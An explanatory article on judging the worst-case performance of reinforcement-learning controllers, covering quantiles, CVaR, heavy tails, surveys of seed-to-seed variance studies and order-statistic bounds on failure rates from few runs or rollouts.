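# Judging the worst-case performance of learned controllers from few training runs

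## What do worst case, heavy tail and tail expansion mean for a learned controller?

A learned controller, or policy, is a trained rather than hand-designed rule that maps what a system observes to the action it takes. For a walking robot, the observations might be joint angles and the tilt of the body, and the actions might be motor torques. Engineers usually train such a rule by reinforcement learning. The controller, generally a neural network, acts in a simulator or on the real machine and receives a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make good scores more likely. A controller can have an excellent average score and still occasionally walk the robot into a wall. The tail of a probability distribution describes how often such failures happen and how bad they get.

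### Runs, episodes and three kinds of worst case

Training a controller involves random choices, which depend on the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator. A new seed changes these choices even when the program, task and settings stay the same. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) attribute the differences between the resulting controllers to the network's random starting weights and to the experience each controller learns from, which varies because each one tries different actions and encounters different noise. They compare a training algorithm to a subspecies of laboratory rat and each trained controller to a single rat, whose performance in one maze is weak evidence about the subspecies.

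A **run** is one complete training of a controller from one random seed. An **episode** is one complete trial of a trained controller, which many papers call a rollout. The **test conditions** are the distribution from which episodes draw their starting states, disturbances and physical parameters, such as floor friction. An episode usually takes much less computation than a run, so published results tend to have many episodes and few runs. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), a paper on using language models to invent reinforcement learning algorithms, reports most of its scores from three seeds, with 20 or 30 evaluation episodes for each.

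Suppose an engineer trains a walking robot's controller five times, each from a different seed. The engineer then has each of the five controllers cross a room 100 times, 80 on a dry floor and 20 on a wet one. The cost of an episode is the crossing time in seconds, and a fall counts as 60 seconds.

| Run | Mean cost, dry floor | Mean cost, wet floor | Mean cost, all 100 episodes | Costliest episode |
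|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.0 | 15.0 | 11.0 | 24 |
| B | 11.0 | 16.0 | 12.0 | 60 |
| C | 10.0 | 20.0 | 12.0 | 31 |
| D | 18.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 27 |
| E | 10.0 | 17.5 | 11.5 | 26 |

Run D is the worst on average, with a mean of 18 seconds, yet its controller never fell and never took longer than 27 seconds. Run B had the worst single episode, though its other results are unremarkable. The wet floor is the worst test condition. The five controllers average 17.3 seconds on it, compared with 11.8 on the dry floor, and C is the slowest there. These problems need different remedies. The engineer can discard D and train again, but has to find out what caused B's worst episode, and may want to include wet floors in training.

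"Worst-case cost" means little unless we specify what the worst case is taken over. The same is true of the performance distribution, the probability distribution of the score, which can be taken over training runs, over the episodes of one controller, or over both together. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) separates the first two, using one measure of risk across training runs and another across rollouts of a fixed policy.

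### The sign convention

From here on, a larger cost is worse, so the bad tail is the upper one. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017) uses this convention and treats a robot's cost as a random variable that may include time, fuel, crashes and mechanical wear. Reinforcement learning papers mostly report returns, where larger is better and the bad tail is the lower one. Changing the sign converts a return to a cost, so a return of −130 becomes a cost of 130, and the 5th percentile of return becomes the 95th percentile of cost.

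### Quantiles and CVaR on ten costs

Take ten costs in seconds, sorted from best to worst:

8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 18, 40

The arithmetic is the same whether the ten numbers are the mean costs of ten runs or of ten episodes of one controller. Their mean is 15, which is higher than seven of the ten.

The **cumulative distribution** F(x) is the probability that the cost is at most x. In the list, F(14) = 0.7 because seven of the ten costs are 14 or less. The other 0.3 is the share of costs above 14.

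The k-th **order statistic** of a sample is its k-th smallest value. The ninth order statistic here is 18, and the tenth, the worst observed cost, is 40.

A **quantile**, or percentile, is the value below which a given share of the distribution lies. *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) defines it as the smallest value z for which F(z) reaches the chosen level. By that rule the 90th percentile of the list is 18 and the 95th is 40. The simplest estimate of a quantile is an order statistic, as *Better Confidence Intervals for Quantiles* (2016) notes. SAS's *Sample quantiles* (2017) compares nine definitions used in common statistical software, three based on rounding and six on interpolation between neighbouring values. One popular interpolation rule looks up position 1 + (n − 1)p in a sorted list of n values.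 For the 95th percentile of ten costs that is position 9.55, a little over halfway from 18 to 40, which gives 30.1 instead of 40. The difference would be too small to notice with thousands of costs, but a report of a 95th percentile from only ten ought to name the rule used.

**CVaR**, conditional value at risk, is the mean cost over the worst stated share of cases. For the worst 20% of the list it is the mean of 18 and 40, which is 29. When the share does not match a whole number of cases, Sarykalin and colleagues count one case in part. The worst 25% of ten costs is two and a half cases, so the 40 and the 18 count fully and the 15 counts half:

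(40 + 18 + 0.5 × 15) / 2.5 = 26.2

With ten costs, the worst 10% is the single value 40. The worst 5% is half of that one case, so its average is also 40. The maximum, the CVaR of the worst 10%, the CVaR of the worst 5% and the 95th percentile (by the first rule above) are therefore all the same observation, and reporting all four gives no more information than reporting one.

Papers define the α in CVaR differently. For the CVaR of the worst 10%, Sarykalin and colleagues write α = 0.9, the level at which the tail begins. Chan and colleagues, who work with returns, write α = 0.1, the share of cases inside the tail. It is safer to write "CVaR of the worst 10%" in words.

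### Heavy tails and what resembles them

"Heavy tail" has an exact meaning, though people from different fields use the phrase for different things. Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, take the exponential distribution as the yardstick. Under an exponential distribution with rate μ, the probability of a cost above x is e^(−μx). A cost X has a **heavy tail** if, for every μ > 0,

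lim sup (as x → ∞) of P(X > x) / e^(−μx) = ∞

X is heavy-tailed if its tail decays more slowly than any exponential, so that the ratio of the tail to the exponential grows without bound. Equivalently, the expected value of e^(sX) is infinite for every s > 0. The normal and exponential distributions don't meet this condition, so they are light-tailed.

The standard example of a heavy-tailed distribution is the Pareto, for which P(X > x) = (x/m)^(−α) above a minimum cost m. The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller index means a heavier tail. With m = 1 second and α = 2, the mean cost is 2 seconds. An exponential distribution with the same mean gives similar probabilities for moderately high costs but much lower probabilities for very high ones. The probability of a cost above 10 seconds is 1% under the Pareto and 0.7% under the exponential. Above 40 seconds, it is about 6 in 10,000 under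 the Pareto and 2 in a billion under the exponential, a difference of a factor of about 300,000.

Heavy tails also change how very large totals arise. *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013) describes this for subexponential distributions, a class that includes the heavy-tailed distributions in common use. A very large sum of values from such a distribution typically results from one enormous value, whereas with light tails it usually results from most of the values being higher than normal. If a robot's repair bills are heavy-tailed, a ruinously expensive year would probably be due to a single accident.

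Three other shapes often pass for a heavy tail.

A distribution is *skewed* when it stretches further on one side than on the other. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) ran each task 100 times and found that the scores of learned controllers are often skewed or two-peaked. Skew is different from a heavy tail, because the exponential distribution is strongly skewed but light-tailed, and a symmetric distribution can have two heavy tails. When Tanaka and Mahmood write of the "heavy tail" of one skewed set of runs, they presumably mean the long side of the histogram. A histogram of 100 runs could not establish the limit in the definition of a heavy tail.

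*A long but bounded tail* has a maximum. The invented robot's cost cannot exceed 60 seconds, so P(X > x) is zero beyond 60 and the tail is light by definition, however many episodes end in a fall. Most benchmark tasks have a similar limit, which can hide how bad the failures were. Patterson and colleagues trained controllers on Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car must get up a hill, and cut episodes off after 200, 500 or 10,000 steps. The runs looked better and far more alike with the short cutoffs. Because a capped cost always has a light tail, it is more useful to ask how much probability sits at or near the cap and what the tail looks like below it.

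A *mixture* is a distribution made of distinct groups, for example runs that learned the task and runs that did not. If group t makes up a share λₜ of the cases and has density fₜ, the mixture has density Σₜ λₜfₜ. *RLDISCOVER* gives a clear example on MountainCar-v0, the common benchmark version of Mountain Car with a cutoff at 200 steps. A run either solves the task, with a return of about −130, or fails at −200, and the paper re-evaluated the task with ten seeds because three were too few. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 controllers on Mountain Car with DQN, a widely used algorithm, and found most returns near −450 and a smaller group near −250. The mean, about −425, describes neither group. A mixture of a few light-tailed groups is itself light-tailed, so almost no returns fall far below those of the failing group.

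These distinctions are hard to see in a small sample. The 40 in the list of ten costs might be a draw from a heavy tail or the only sampled run from a failing group. Some published descriptions are ambiguous in the same way. Patterson and colleagues call DQN's scores on another small task "long-tailed" because about 5% of runs do very badly, which would fit either explanation.

### Tail expansion

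"Tail expansion" is not a settled statistical term. Here, **tail expansion** means that the extreme quantiles of a cost distribution move towards worse values by more than the median does. The change might be from an old training method to a new one, or from dry floors to wet floors for the same controller. If Q(p) is the p-quantile before the change and Q′(p) is the same quantile after it, the tail expands at the 95th percentile when Q′(0.95) − Q(0.95) is positive and greater than Q′(0.5) − Q(0.5).

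If the median crossing time rises from 12 to 13 seconds and the 95th percentile rises from 15 to 21, the tail has expanded by 5 seconds relative to the median. If the median instead falls from 12 to 10 seconds and the 95th percentile stays at 15, the gap between them still grows, but this is not tail expansion because the tail has not got worse.

Different changes can raise a high percentile by the same amount. The table below starts from normally distributed costs with a mean of 12 seconds and a standard deviation of 2 seconds, and alters them in four ways, each sized to give nearly the same 95th percentile.

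| Costs in seconds | Median | 75th percentile | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 12.0 | 13.3 | 15.3 | 16.7 | 18.2 |
| Shift: every cost rises by 1.5 | 13.5 | 14.8 | 16.8 | 18.2 | 19.7 |
| Wider spread: standard deviation of 3 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 16.9 | 19.0 | 21.3 |
| Heavier tail: upper half follows a power-law tail with index 2 | 12.0 | 13.3 | 16.8 | 23.5 | 48.9 |
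| Failing group: 4% of cases now cost about 55 | 12.1 | 13.6 | 16.6 | 56.3 | 58.9 |

(The heavier tail is a Student t distribution with two degrees of freedom, scaled to keep the 75th percentile where it was. The failing group has a standard deviation of 2.)

The 95th percentile alone cannot distinguish these four changes. The shift is visible in the median, but it moves every quantile equally, so it is not tail expansion. The other three all count as tail expansion, though only the heavier tail is heavy in the formal sense. A wider spread multiplies all distances from the median by the same factor, here 1.5, so the 99th percentile stays about 3.4 times as far from the median as the 75th. That ratio rises to 8.5 with the heavier tail and to about 30 with the failing group. Further out, costs in the heavy tail keep climbing and eventually pass 100 seconds, while those in the failing group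 stay near 55.

These differences are hard to detect in practice because the heavier tail and the failing group are nearly identical up to the 95th percentile and separate only in the worst 4% of cases. At the 97th percentile, the cost is about 18 seconds with the heavier tail and about 54 with the failing group. An engineer can collect thousands of cases if they are episodes, but if they are training runs and there are only five, that worst 4% can't be measured directly.

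A tail can also grow because the test conditions change, even though the controller stays the same. Distributional robustness is the study of how bad performance can get in that situation. Researchers set limits on how far the test distribution may shift, then look for the highest expected cost, or the highest CVaR, that any distribution within those limits can produce.

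## How widely do scores vary when a controller is trained many times?

A simulated training run needs only computing time, so a few research groups have trained the same kind of controller dozens or hundreds of times on one task. That many runs show the shape of the score distribution. The scores in this section are returns or success rates, so higher is better and the worst runs are in the lower tail.

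### One hundred runs on each of 59 tasks

The broadest recent evidence comes from Tanaka and Mahmood, who tested two popular training algorithms on 59 simulated control tasks. They ran each algorithm 100 times on each task, for a total of 11,800 runs. PPO (proximal policy optimization) improves a controller in small steps from experience it has just gathered, while SAC (soft actor-critic) also reuses older experience. Forty-eight of the tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a benchmark that ranges from swinging up a pendulum to making a humanoid figure run, and the other eleven come from Gymnasium, a similar collection. Each PPO run lasted 10 million simulation steps, and each SAC run lasted 1 million.

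Tanaka and Mahmood score a run by its average return over every episode of training, including the early ones before the controller had learned much. This differs from the final controller's score. Suppose two PPO runs each last 10,000 episodes and earn nothing until they learn the task, then 900 per episode. If one learns it after 1,000 episodes and the other after 6,000, their scores are 810 and 360, even though their final controllers are equally good. Tanaka and Mahmood also give averages over the last 100,000 steps, about 100 full-length episodes. Those are closer to the quality of the final controller, though it is still learning and trying out actions during those steps.

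The histograms were roughly normal, single-peaked but skewed, or two-peaked. Only about 32% of the distributions, or roughly 38 of 118, passed the Shapiro–Wilk test at the 5% significance level. This test checks whether a sample could plausibly have come from a normal distribution. The true share of normal distributions may be even lower, because 100 runs can be too few to reveal a mild departure from normality. A failed test doesn't necessarily mean a bad tail, since a few unusually good runs can also make a distribution fail.

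One of the two-peaked cases is PPO on the pendulum task, in which the controller must swing a hanging pendulum upright and keep it there. About 30% of the runs failed and formed a peak near zero, separate from the runs that succeeded. On another task, making a two-legged figure stand, PPO's returns ranged from about 200 to 900.

### How much depends on the algorithm

Tanaka and Mahmood also made 100 runs per task with TD-MPC and its successor TD-MPC2. Both learn a model of how the system responds to actions and use it to plan a few steps ahead. The table gives averages over DeepMind Control tasks, as percentages of the maximum return of 1,000. The percentiles are for the last 100,000 steps and cover all 48 tasks. "Spread" is the distance from the 5th to the 95th percentile, averaged over the 21 tasks on which all four algorithms had a 95th percentile of at least 200.

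| Algorithm | Steps per run | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Spread, all of training | Spread, last 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10 million | 21.1 | 30.5 | 39.2 | 29.3 | 33.4 |
| SAC | 1 million | 25.9 | 32.1 | 40.7 | 19.9 | 25.3 |
| TD-MPC | 500,000 | 41.6 | 48.6 | 53.0 | 12.0 | 10.5 |
| TD-MPC2 | 500,000 | 38.7 | 50.2 | 54.0 | 18.2 | 17.5 |

TD-MPC used one-twentieth as many training steps as PPO, but its scores at the end of training had about a third of the spread and a median about 1.6 times as high. A wide spread can therefore be avoided on these tasks.

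The last two columns also help show whether scores differed only because some runs learned later than others. If so, the spread should shrink towards the end of training as the late runs catch up. It grew for PPO and SAC, so many of their runs must have been heading for different levels of performance, at least within the training time allowed.

The width of the spread doesn't show whether scores extend further below the median or above it. In the last 100,000 steps, TD-MPC2's 5th percentile was 11.5 points below its median, while its 95th percentile was only 3.8 points above. SAC's scores extended further upward, with 6.1 points below the median and 8.6 above. TD-MPC2's scores extend further downward probably because a typical run is already close to the best the algorithm can do on many tasks, which leaves much more room below than above.

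A small spread can also mean that every run failed, with scores near zero, so the spread should be reported with the median. Tanaka and Mahmood left 27 tasks out of the spread comparison because at least one algorithm had a 95th percentile below 200 on them. PPO was below that threshold on 26 of the 48 tasks and TD-MPC on 17.

An algorithm with better average performance does not necessarily have a smaller spread. Tanaka and Mahmood also compared DQN with Rainbow, a later algorithm that adds several improvements to DQN, on five Atari video games. Averaged over the games, Rainbow's 5th percentile near the end of training was 60.7% of the scale, far above DQN's 95th percentile of 31.8%, but the spreads were similar, at 20.8 points for Rainbow and 23.6 for DQN.

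### Runs that never start learning

In an earlier study, *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) investigated why some training runs fail. They trained DrQ-v2, an algorithm that learns to control simulated robots from camera images, with 40 seeds on each of five DeepMind Control tasks and tested the controllers over ten episodes. They chose the tasks with the highest relative variance in previously published results, so their numbers overstate how unstable the algorithm is on the benchmark as a whole.

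On some of these tasks, a few runs caused most of the variance. The clearest example was making a two-legged figure walk. Several runs made no progress in the first 500 episodes, and most of those had still made none after 1,000. The other runs were quite similar to one another. The mean return was 769 and the standard deviation was 350. For comparison, if one run in five scored zero and the others all scored 960, the mean would be 768 and the standard deviation would be 384.

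Bjorck and colleagues then tested several possible causes of this variation. One was that some runs have unlucky starting weights or first experiences. The researchers trained pairs of runs that shared both but were otherwise random, and found almost no correlation between the two scores in a pair. Another was that small mistakes sharply reduce the return, but when they replaced a growing share of a trained controller's actions with random ones, its return declined gradually. Poor image processing early in training didn't seem to be responsible either. Giving the network pretrained image-processing weights left the average standard deviation at 174 or 188, depending on the learning rate, compared with 181 before.

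In the failed runs, the controller's actions stayed stuck near their limits. The last layer of the controller produces a number for each action, and a function called tanh squeezes that number into the range from −1 to 1. Tanh is almost flat for large inputs, so when the last layer's outputs become very large, the actions stick near −1 or 1 and small changes to the network's weights hardly affect them. The training algorithm adjusts each weight based on its effect on the actions, so it then gets almost no information about how to improve the weights. All the runs seemed to begin in this state. Most got out of it, but the failed runs stayed in it and never learned.

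The most effective single remedy was penultimate normalization, which keeps the inputs to the last layer from growing without limit by scaling them to a fixed length. With ten seeds, applying it to the controller's network reduced the standard deviation on the walking task from 350 to 8. Two common ways of stabilizing training, gradually increasing the learning rate and capping the size of updates, left that standard deviation above 420. Spectral normalization, which limits how strongly a layer can amplify its inputs, lowered the average standard deviation over the five tasks from 181 to 105, but it also lowered the average return from 405 to 279.

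Bjorck and colleagues combined penultimate normalization with a penalty on large outputs and some extra training of the image-processing layers, then repeated the experiment with 40 seeds.

| Task | Mean return, original | Mean return, modified | Standard deviation, original | Standard deviation, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot swing-up | 122 | 228 | 76 | 59 |
| Finger turn, hard | 279 | 654 | 221 | 183 |
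| Hopper hop | 176 | 231 | 90 | 41 |
| Reacher, hard | 678 | 893 | 167 | 120 |
| Walker walk | 769 | 964 | 350 | 6 |

The average standard deviation fell from 181 to 82, and the walking task alone accounts for 69% of that fall. The improvement came largely from removing one group of failed runs. The spread stayed large on the finger task, in which a robot finger has to turn an object to a target. Rewards there are sparse, meaning the controller gets no reward until it is close to the goal. When Bjorck and colleagues extended the test to 21 tasks, four of the five with the largest remaining standard deviations had sparse rewards.

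They cautioned that the best remedy probably depends on the algorithm, and Tanaka and Mahmood's results support this. Penultimate normalization and layer normalization (which rescales the signals within each layer) either narrowed PPO's spread or raised its median, especially when combined. With SAC, the same methods generally left the spread unchanged or widened it. Tanaka and Mahmood kept each algorithm's other settings fixed, so a retuned SAC might have responded better.

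### When most runs fail

Failed runs were a minority on the pendulum and walking tasks, but they can be the majority. In *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) trained DQN 250 times with the same default settings on Cartpole, a simple task in which a cart has to balance a pole. They scored each run by its average return over 100,000 learning steps, where a score above 300 counts as solving the task. About 70% of the runs clustered around 20, which is no better than choosing actions at random, and the other 30% clustered around 250.

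As with DQN on Mountain Car, the mean describes neither group. Weighting the two peaks by their shares gives 89, which suggests a mediocre controller even though DQN usually learns nothing. In an experiment with only three runs, all three would land in the lower peak about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34), missing the successful group.

In the same experiments, Patterson and colleagues trained DQN on Puddle World, a navigation task with areas to avoid, using different step sizes, which control how much the network changes in each update. At each step size they show, the runs had one peak near −600 and another near −200. Smaller steps increased the share of runs in the better peak, but the peaks stayed in place. The median could therefore jump from one peak to the other without the successful controllers getting any better.

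On Cartpole, the best step size depended on the aim. A step size of 2⁻⁹ gave the highest average score, 2⁻¹⁰ gave the best individual runs, and 2⁻⁷ gave the fewest catastrophic failures. An engineer who tunes for the average may therefore accept more failed runs than necessary. A distribution of scores published from many runs with one set of settings may also be a poor guide to how the same algorithm performs with other settings.

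### Does learning from fixed data reduce the spread?

Tanaka and Mahmood compared their reinforcement learning results with supervised learning, in which a network learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. They trained two image classifiers and an object detector 100 times each. The 5th and 95th percentile scores were at most 5% of the scale apart, and no run collapsed. Even TD-MPC, the most consistent of their four control algorithms, had about twice that spread.

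One likely reason for the difference is that a reinforcement learning controller collects its own training data. A controller that behaves badly early in training collects less useful data, which can keep it behaving badly. If this is right, controllers trained by offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed set of recorded experience, should vary less. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) studied offline training on simulated maze and manipulation tasks and found little variance in success rate between seeds. The variance averaged 0.001 to 0.006 depending on the algorithm and task, or a standard deviation of about 3 to 8 percentage points. This result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the tasks and algorithms also differed from Tanaka and Mahmood's.

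Controllers trained on the same data can still behave differently. In imitation learning, a controller is trained by supervised learning to copy recorded human demonstrations. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) describes four runs of SmolVLA, a pretrained model that turns camera images and instructions into movements, on a low-cost robot arm. The runs used the same 200 demonstrations but different random seeds. Their errors in predicting actions from demonstrations held back for testing differed by only about 1%, yet the arm started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of ten trials, depending on the run. Differences this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. For ACT, another imitation method tested on the arm, the differences in success were small enough to be explained by chance.

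The supervised measure was nearly identical across the SmolVLA runs, but the robot's behaviour varied. A small error in a test on recorded data affects only one prediction, whereas on the robot each action changes the next camera image, so a small error at the start can determine whether the arm ever starts moving. Controllers trained in a similar way to image classifiers therefore may not have the low spread that Tanaka and Mahmood found for those classifiers.

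*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), which also used a low-cost arm, found a large difference between two training runs of Diffusion Policy, a different imitation method. With 100 demonstrations, one controller succeeded in 6 of 10 trials. The other failed in all 10, and again in all 10 trials of a repeat test. Both usually missed the ball on their first grasp, but the better controller recovered and reached it in 7 of 10 trials, while the other did so in 2 of 20. Two runs are enough to show that results can differ this much, but too few to estimate how often a run turns out as badly as the worse one.

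### Other recent studies have fewer runs

Apart from Tanaka and Mahmood's, studies from 2025 and 2026 with 50 or more runs on robot locomotion or manipulation are hard to find. Twenty runs is a lot by current standards. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning with safety limits, has 20 runs on each of eight tasks. On two of those tasks, the first three runs had similar scores, but scores across all 20 varied more widely.

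Scores can vary widely across runs even when there is no separate group of failures. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports 20 runs on a task in which the controller must reach a stated goal and is rewarded only on arrival. Success rates in the final evaluation ranged from about 0.26 to 0.67, with most runs scattered between 0.3 and 0.55, so a few anomalous runs cannot explain the variation.

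In the same 20 runs, the training score was an imperfect substitute for a test of the finished controller. The run with the highest success rate over its last 100 training episodes succeeded 68% of the time in those episodes but only 53% in evaluation. Another run did better in evaluation, at 59%, although it had succeeded in only 31% of its last 100 training episodes.

Controllers that score well in simulation can also differ in ways that matter on a real machine. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), controllers for inserting a peg into a hole learned different techniques from different seeds. Some dropped the peg above the hole and caught it again to turn it around. This worked in simulation but needed precise timing, and it tended to fail on the real robot. The researchers therefore trained several controllers and kept the one that succeeded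 most often when they added random noise to its actions. Because the published controller was selected this way, its performance is weak evidence of what a new seed would produce.

Scores may also have two peaks outside robotics. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), which studies agents that operate a computer, reports that 40% of runs on its hardest task scored around 0.09 and 60% around 0.80. The evidence is thin because there were only ten runs, and a test for more than one peak gave p = 0.07. In that experiment, the choice of training data explained 48% of the variance and the random seed at most 10%. Runs that differ only in their seeds could therefore understate the variation an engineer should expect when collecting new data before retraining.

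### Are these distributions heavy-tailed?

Skewed and two-peaked distributions of scores are both common, so it isn't safe to assume that scores are roughly normal. About two thirds of Tanaka and Mahmood's distributions failed the normality test. Groups of failed runs appeared with PPO, DrQ-v2 and DQN, which learn in quite different ways. Many distributions still have a single peak, and how often each shape occurs depends on the task, the algorithm and its settings.

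Returns on the 48 DeepMind Control tasks lie between 0 and 1,000. Like those of any bounded score, their distributions are light-tailed in the formal sense, even though runs that learn nothing cluster near zero.

Not all eleven Gymnasium tasks have such a limit by design, but the observed returns there show no sign of extreme losses either. Tanaka and Mahmood list returns from −365 to 5,787 for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and from −529 to 8,718 for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner.

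The scores also average over many episodes, so they would hide a rare disaster. In a PPO run of 10,000 episodes, a single episode that is 1,000 points worse than usual lowers the average by 0.1. A trained controller can fail suddenly after many good episodes, and such a failure would barely change the distribution of run averages. Benchmark returns usually don't measure repair costs or injuries, so these could have a heavy tail even if the scores don't.

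For run scores like these, reporting that "thirty per cent of PPO runs failed to swing up the pendulum" is more accurate than calling the scores "heavy-tailed". An engineer can use the failure rate to estimate how many failures to expect. "Heavy-tailed" suggests that the next failure could be far worse than any seen so far, which the data don't support.

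## How much can three, five or ten runs say about the worst cases?

Tanaka and Mahmood could estimate PPO's failure rate on the pendulum task at about 30% because they had 100 runs. Most experiments are far smaller. For example, *RN-D* (2026), a paper on a new design for learned controllers, reports means over five seeds. With so few runs, basic probability limits how much anyone can learn about the worst cases, whatever statistic they compute.

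The limits below require runs to be independent draws from one distribution, which is a reasonable assumption if each run has its own seed and nothing else changes. The distribution can have any shape. "95% confidence" means that the method gives a correct bound in at least 95% of repeated experiments.

### The chance of missing a failure mode

Suppose a share p of runs fail. One run avoids failure with probability 1 − p, so n independent runs all avoid it with probability

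(1 − p)^n

With p = 0.3, the chance of seeing no failures is 34% in three runs, 17% in five and 3% in ten. If many research groups repeated the pendulum experiment with five runs each, about one group in six would see no failures and might call PPO reliable on that task. Rarer failures are easy to miss even with ten runs. If a failure occurs in 10% of runs, the chance of not seeing it is 59% in five runs and 35% in ten.

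More sophisticated analysis of the same runs doesn't help. A bootstrap interval, for instance, only resamples the observed scores, so it can't include a failure that didn't occur in those runs.

### When no run has failed

An engineer usually has the reverse problem of working out how high the true failure rate could still be after n runs without a failure.

A failure rate of p produces n successes in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If that probability is below 5%, the successes are good evidence against p. The highest rate that they don't rule out satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

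p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This upper bound is 63% for three runs, 45% for five and 26% for ten. Five successes out of five are therefore compatible with an algorithm that fails almost half the time. For 20 runs or more, 3/n is a good approximation, so 50 runs without a failure give a bound of about 6%.

A single failure leaves the failure rate even more uncertain. For k failures in n runs, the upper bound is the highest failure rate at which k or fewer failures would still have at least a 5% probability. For one failure in five runs, the upper bound is 66% and the matching lower bound is 1%, so failures might be rare or might occur in most runs.

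*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) shows how wide such ranges are with ten runs. The paper tests methods of generating and training robot controllers, with ten independent trials per method and task, and lists the 95% interval for every possible number of successes. The interval is 0% to 28% for no successes, 24% to 76% for five, and 72% to 100% for ten. These are Wilson intervals, a common approximation that doesn't always achieve 95% coverage. An exact two-sided interval for no successes would reach 31%.

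### From the worst run to a quantile

Often the results are a list of costs with no clear line between success and failure. We can then use the same reasoning to find which quantile of the cost distribution the worst observed cost can bound.

As before, Q(τ) is the τ-quantile of cost, here taken over runs. The worst of n costs lies below Q(τ) only if all n costs do. Each cost lies below Q(τ) with probability at most τ, so all of them do with probability at most τ^n. The worst observed cost is therefore at or above Q(τ) with probability at least 1 − τ^n.

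The worst of n independent runs falls below the τ-quantile of cost with probability τ^n. For it to be an upper bound on that quantile with 95% confidence, τ^n must be at most 0.05. With five runs, the highest τ that meets this condition is 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.55. At that confidence level, the worst of five runs is therefore an upper bound on only the 55th percentile of cost, just above the median.

The argument extends to any order statistic. The k-th smallest cost is at or above Q(τ) exactly when fewer than k of the n costs lie below Q(τ). The number of costs below Q(τ) follows a binomial distribution with a success probability of at most τ, so

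P(k-th smallest cost ≥ Q(τ)) ≥ Σ (from i = 0 to k − 1) of C(n, i) τ^i (1 − τ)^(n − i)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. To bound Q(τ), an engineer takes the smallest k for which the right-hand side reaches 0.95. Setting k = n gives back 1 − τ^n, which is the most that any order statistic can achieve. If even that is below 0.95, the sample is too small. The minimum number of runs is

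n = ln 0.05 / ln τ, rounded up

This comes to 29 runs for the 90th percentile, 59 for the 95th and 299 for the 99th.

| Runs | Chance of missing a 30% failure mode | Chance of missing a 10% failure mode | Chance of missing a 1% failure mode | Upper bound on the failure rate if no run fails | Highest percentile of cost bounded by the worst run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34% | 73% | 97% | 63% | 37th |
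| 5 | 17% | 59% | 95% | 45% | 55th |
| 10 | 3% | 35% | 90% | 26% | 74th |
| 29 | below 0.1% | 5% | 75% | 10% | 90th |
| 50 | below 0.1% | 0.5% | 61% | 6% | 94th |
| 59 | below 0.1% | 0.2% | 55% | 5% | 95th |
| 299 | below 0.1% | below 0.1% | 5% | 1% | 99th |

(The last two columns use 95% confidence.)

The last two columns add up to 100 because they come from the same calculation. If "failure" means a cost above some threshold, then ruling out a failure rate above 10% is the same as showing that the 90th percentile is no higher than the threshold.

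With these minimum numbers of runs, the bound is the worst observed cost, which may be far above the quantile. With more runs, a less extreme cost can serve as the bound. The second-worst cost bounds the 90th percentile with 46 runs and the 95th with 93.

The calculation also shows that interpolating between the costs of five runs usually underestimates the 95th percentile. All five costs lie below the true value 77% of the time (0.95⁵), which makes any such estimate too low. With ten runs, this still happens 60% of the time.

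Advice on the number of seeds usually concerns the mean, which small samples estimate better than they do the worst cases. In *CRAX*, the half-width of the 95% confidence interval for the mean fell from about 90% of the mean with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. The paper concludes that using more than five seeds adds little on most tasks, but extra runs are much more useful for judging the tail. If no run fails, going from five runs to 29 lowers the upper bound on the failure rate from 45% to 10%.

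### The same bound applied to robot episodes

A training run takes far more computation than a simulated episode, so the order-statistic bound is much more practical for a single finished controller. In *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) treat the simulator as a random-number generator that returns one performance measurement per rollout. The bound then depends only on the number of rollouts and the chosen confidence, however complicated the robot is. Statisticians have known the bound since 1945, but Vincent and colleagues believe they were the first to apply it to the performance of a control policy.

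They tested it on the Half Cheetah task. The controller was a fixed sequence of actions, and only the robot's starting state varied. They used 10,000 rollouts to estimate the true 70th percentile of cost, then computed the bound 1,000 times, each time from 100 new rollouts. By the formula above, the bound at 80% confidence is the 75th smallest of the 100 costs. This bound was at or above the true percentile in at least 80% of the repetitions, as the theory requires.

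Five rollouts are the minimum for bounding the 70th percentile at 80% confidence, which is a lenient standard. Bounding the 95th percentile at 95% confidence takes at least 59.

In another experiment, Vincent and colleagues used only ten rollouts to decide whether a controller was safe, meaning that it kept the Ant robot's body within a set range of heights in at least 70% of rollouts. A controller passed if the upper bound on its failure rate, at 80% confidence, was no more than 30%, which allowed at most one failure in the ten rollouts. They repeated the test 1,000 times on each of 20 randomly generated controllers, and those that were truly unsafe passed less than 20% of the time, as intended.

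Because the sample is small, the test often rejects safe controllers. One that fails in 20% of rollouts meets the standard, but it has at most one failure in ten rollouts, and so passes, only 38% of the time. More rollouts would let the engineer accept more of the safe controllers without accepting more of the unsafe ones.

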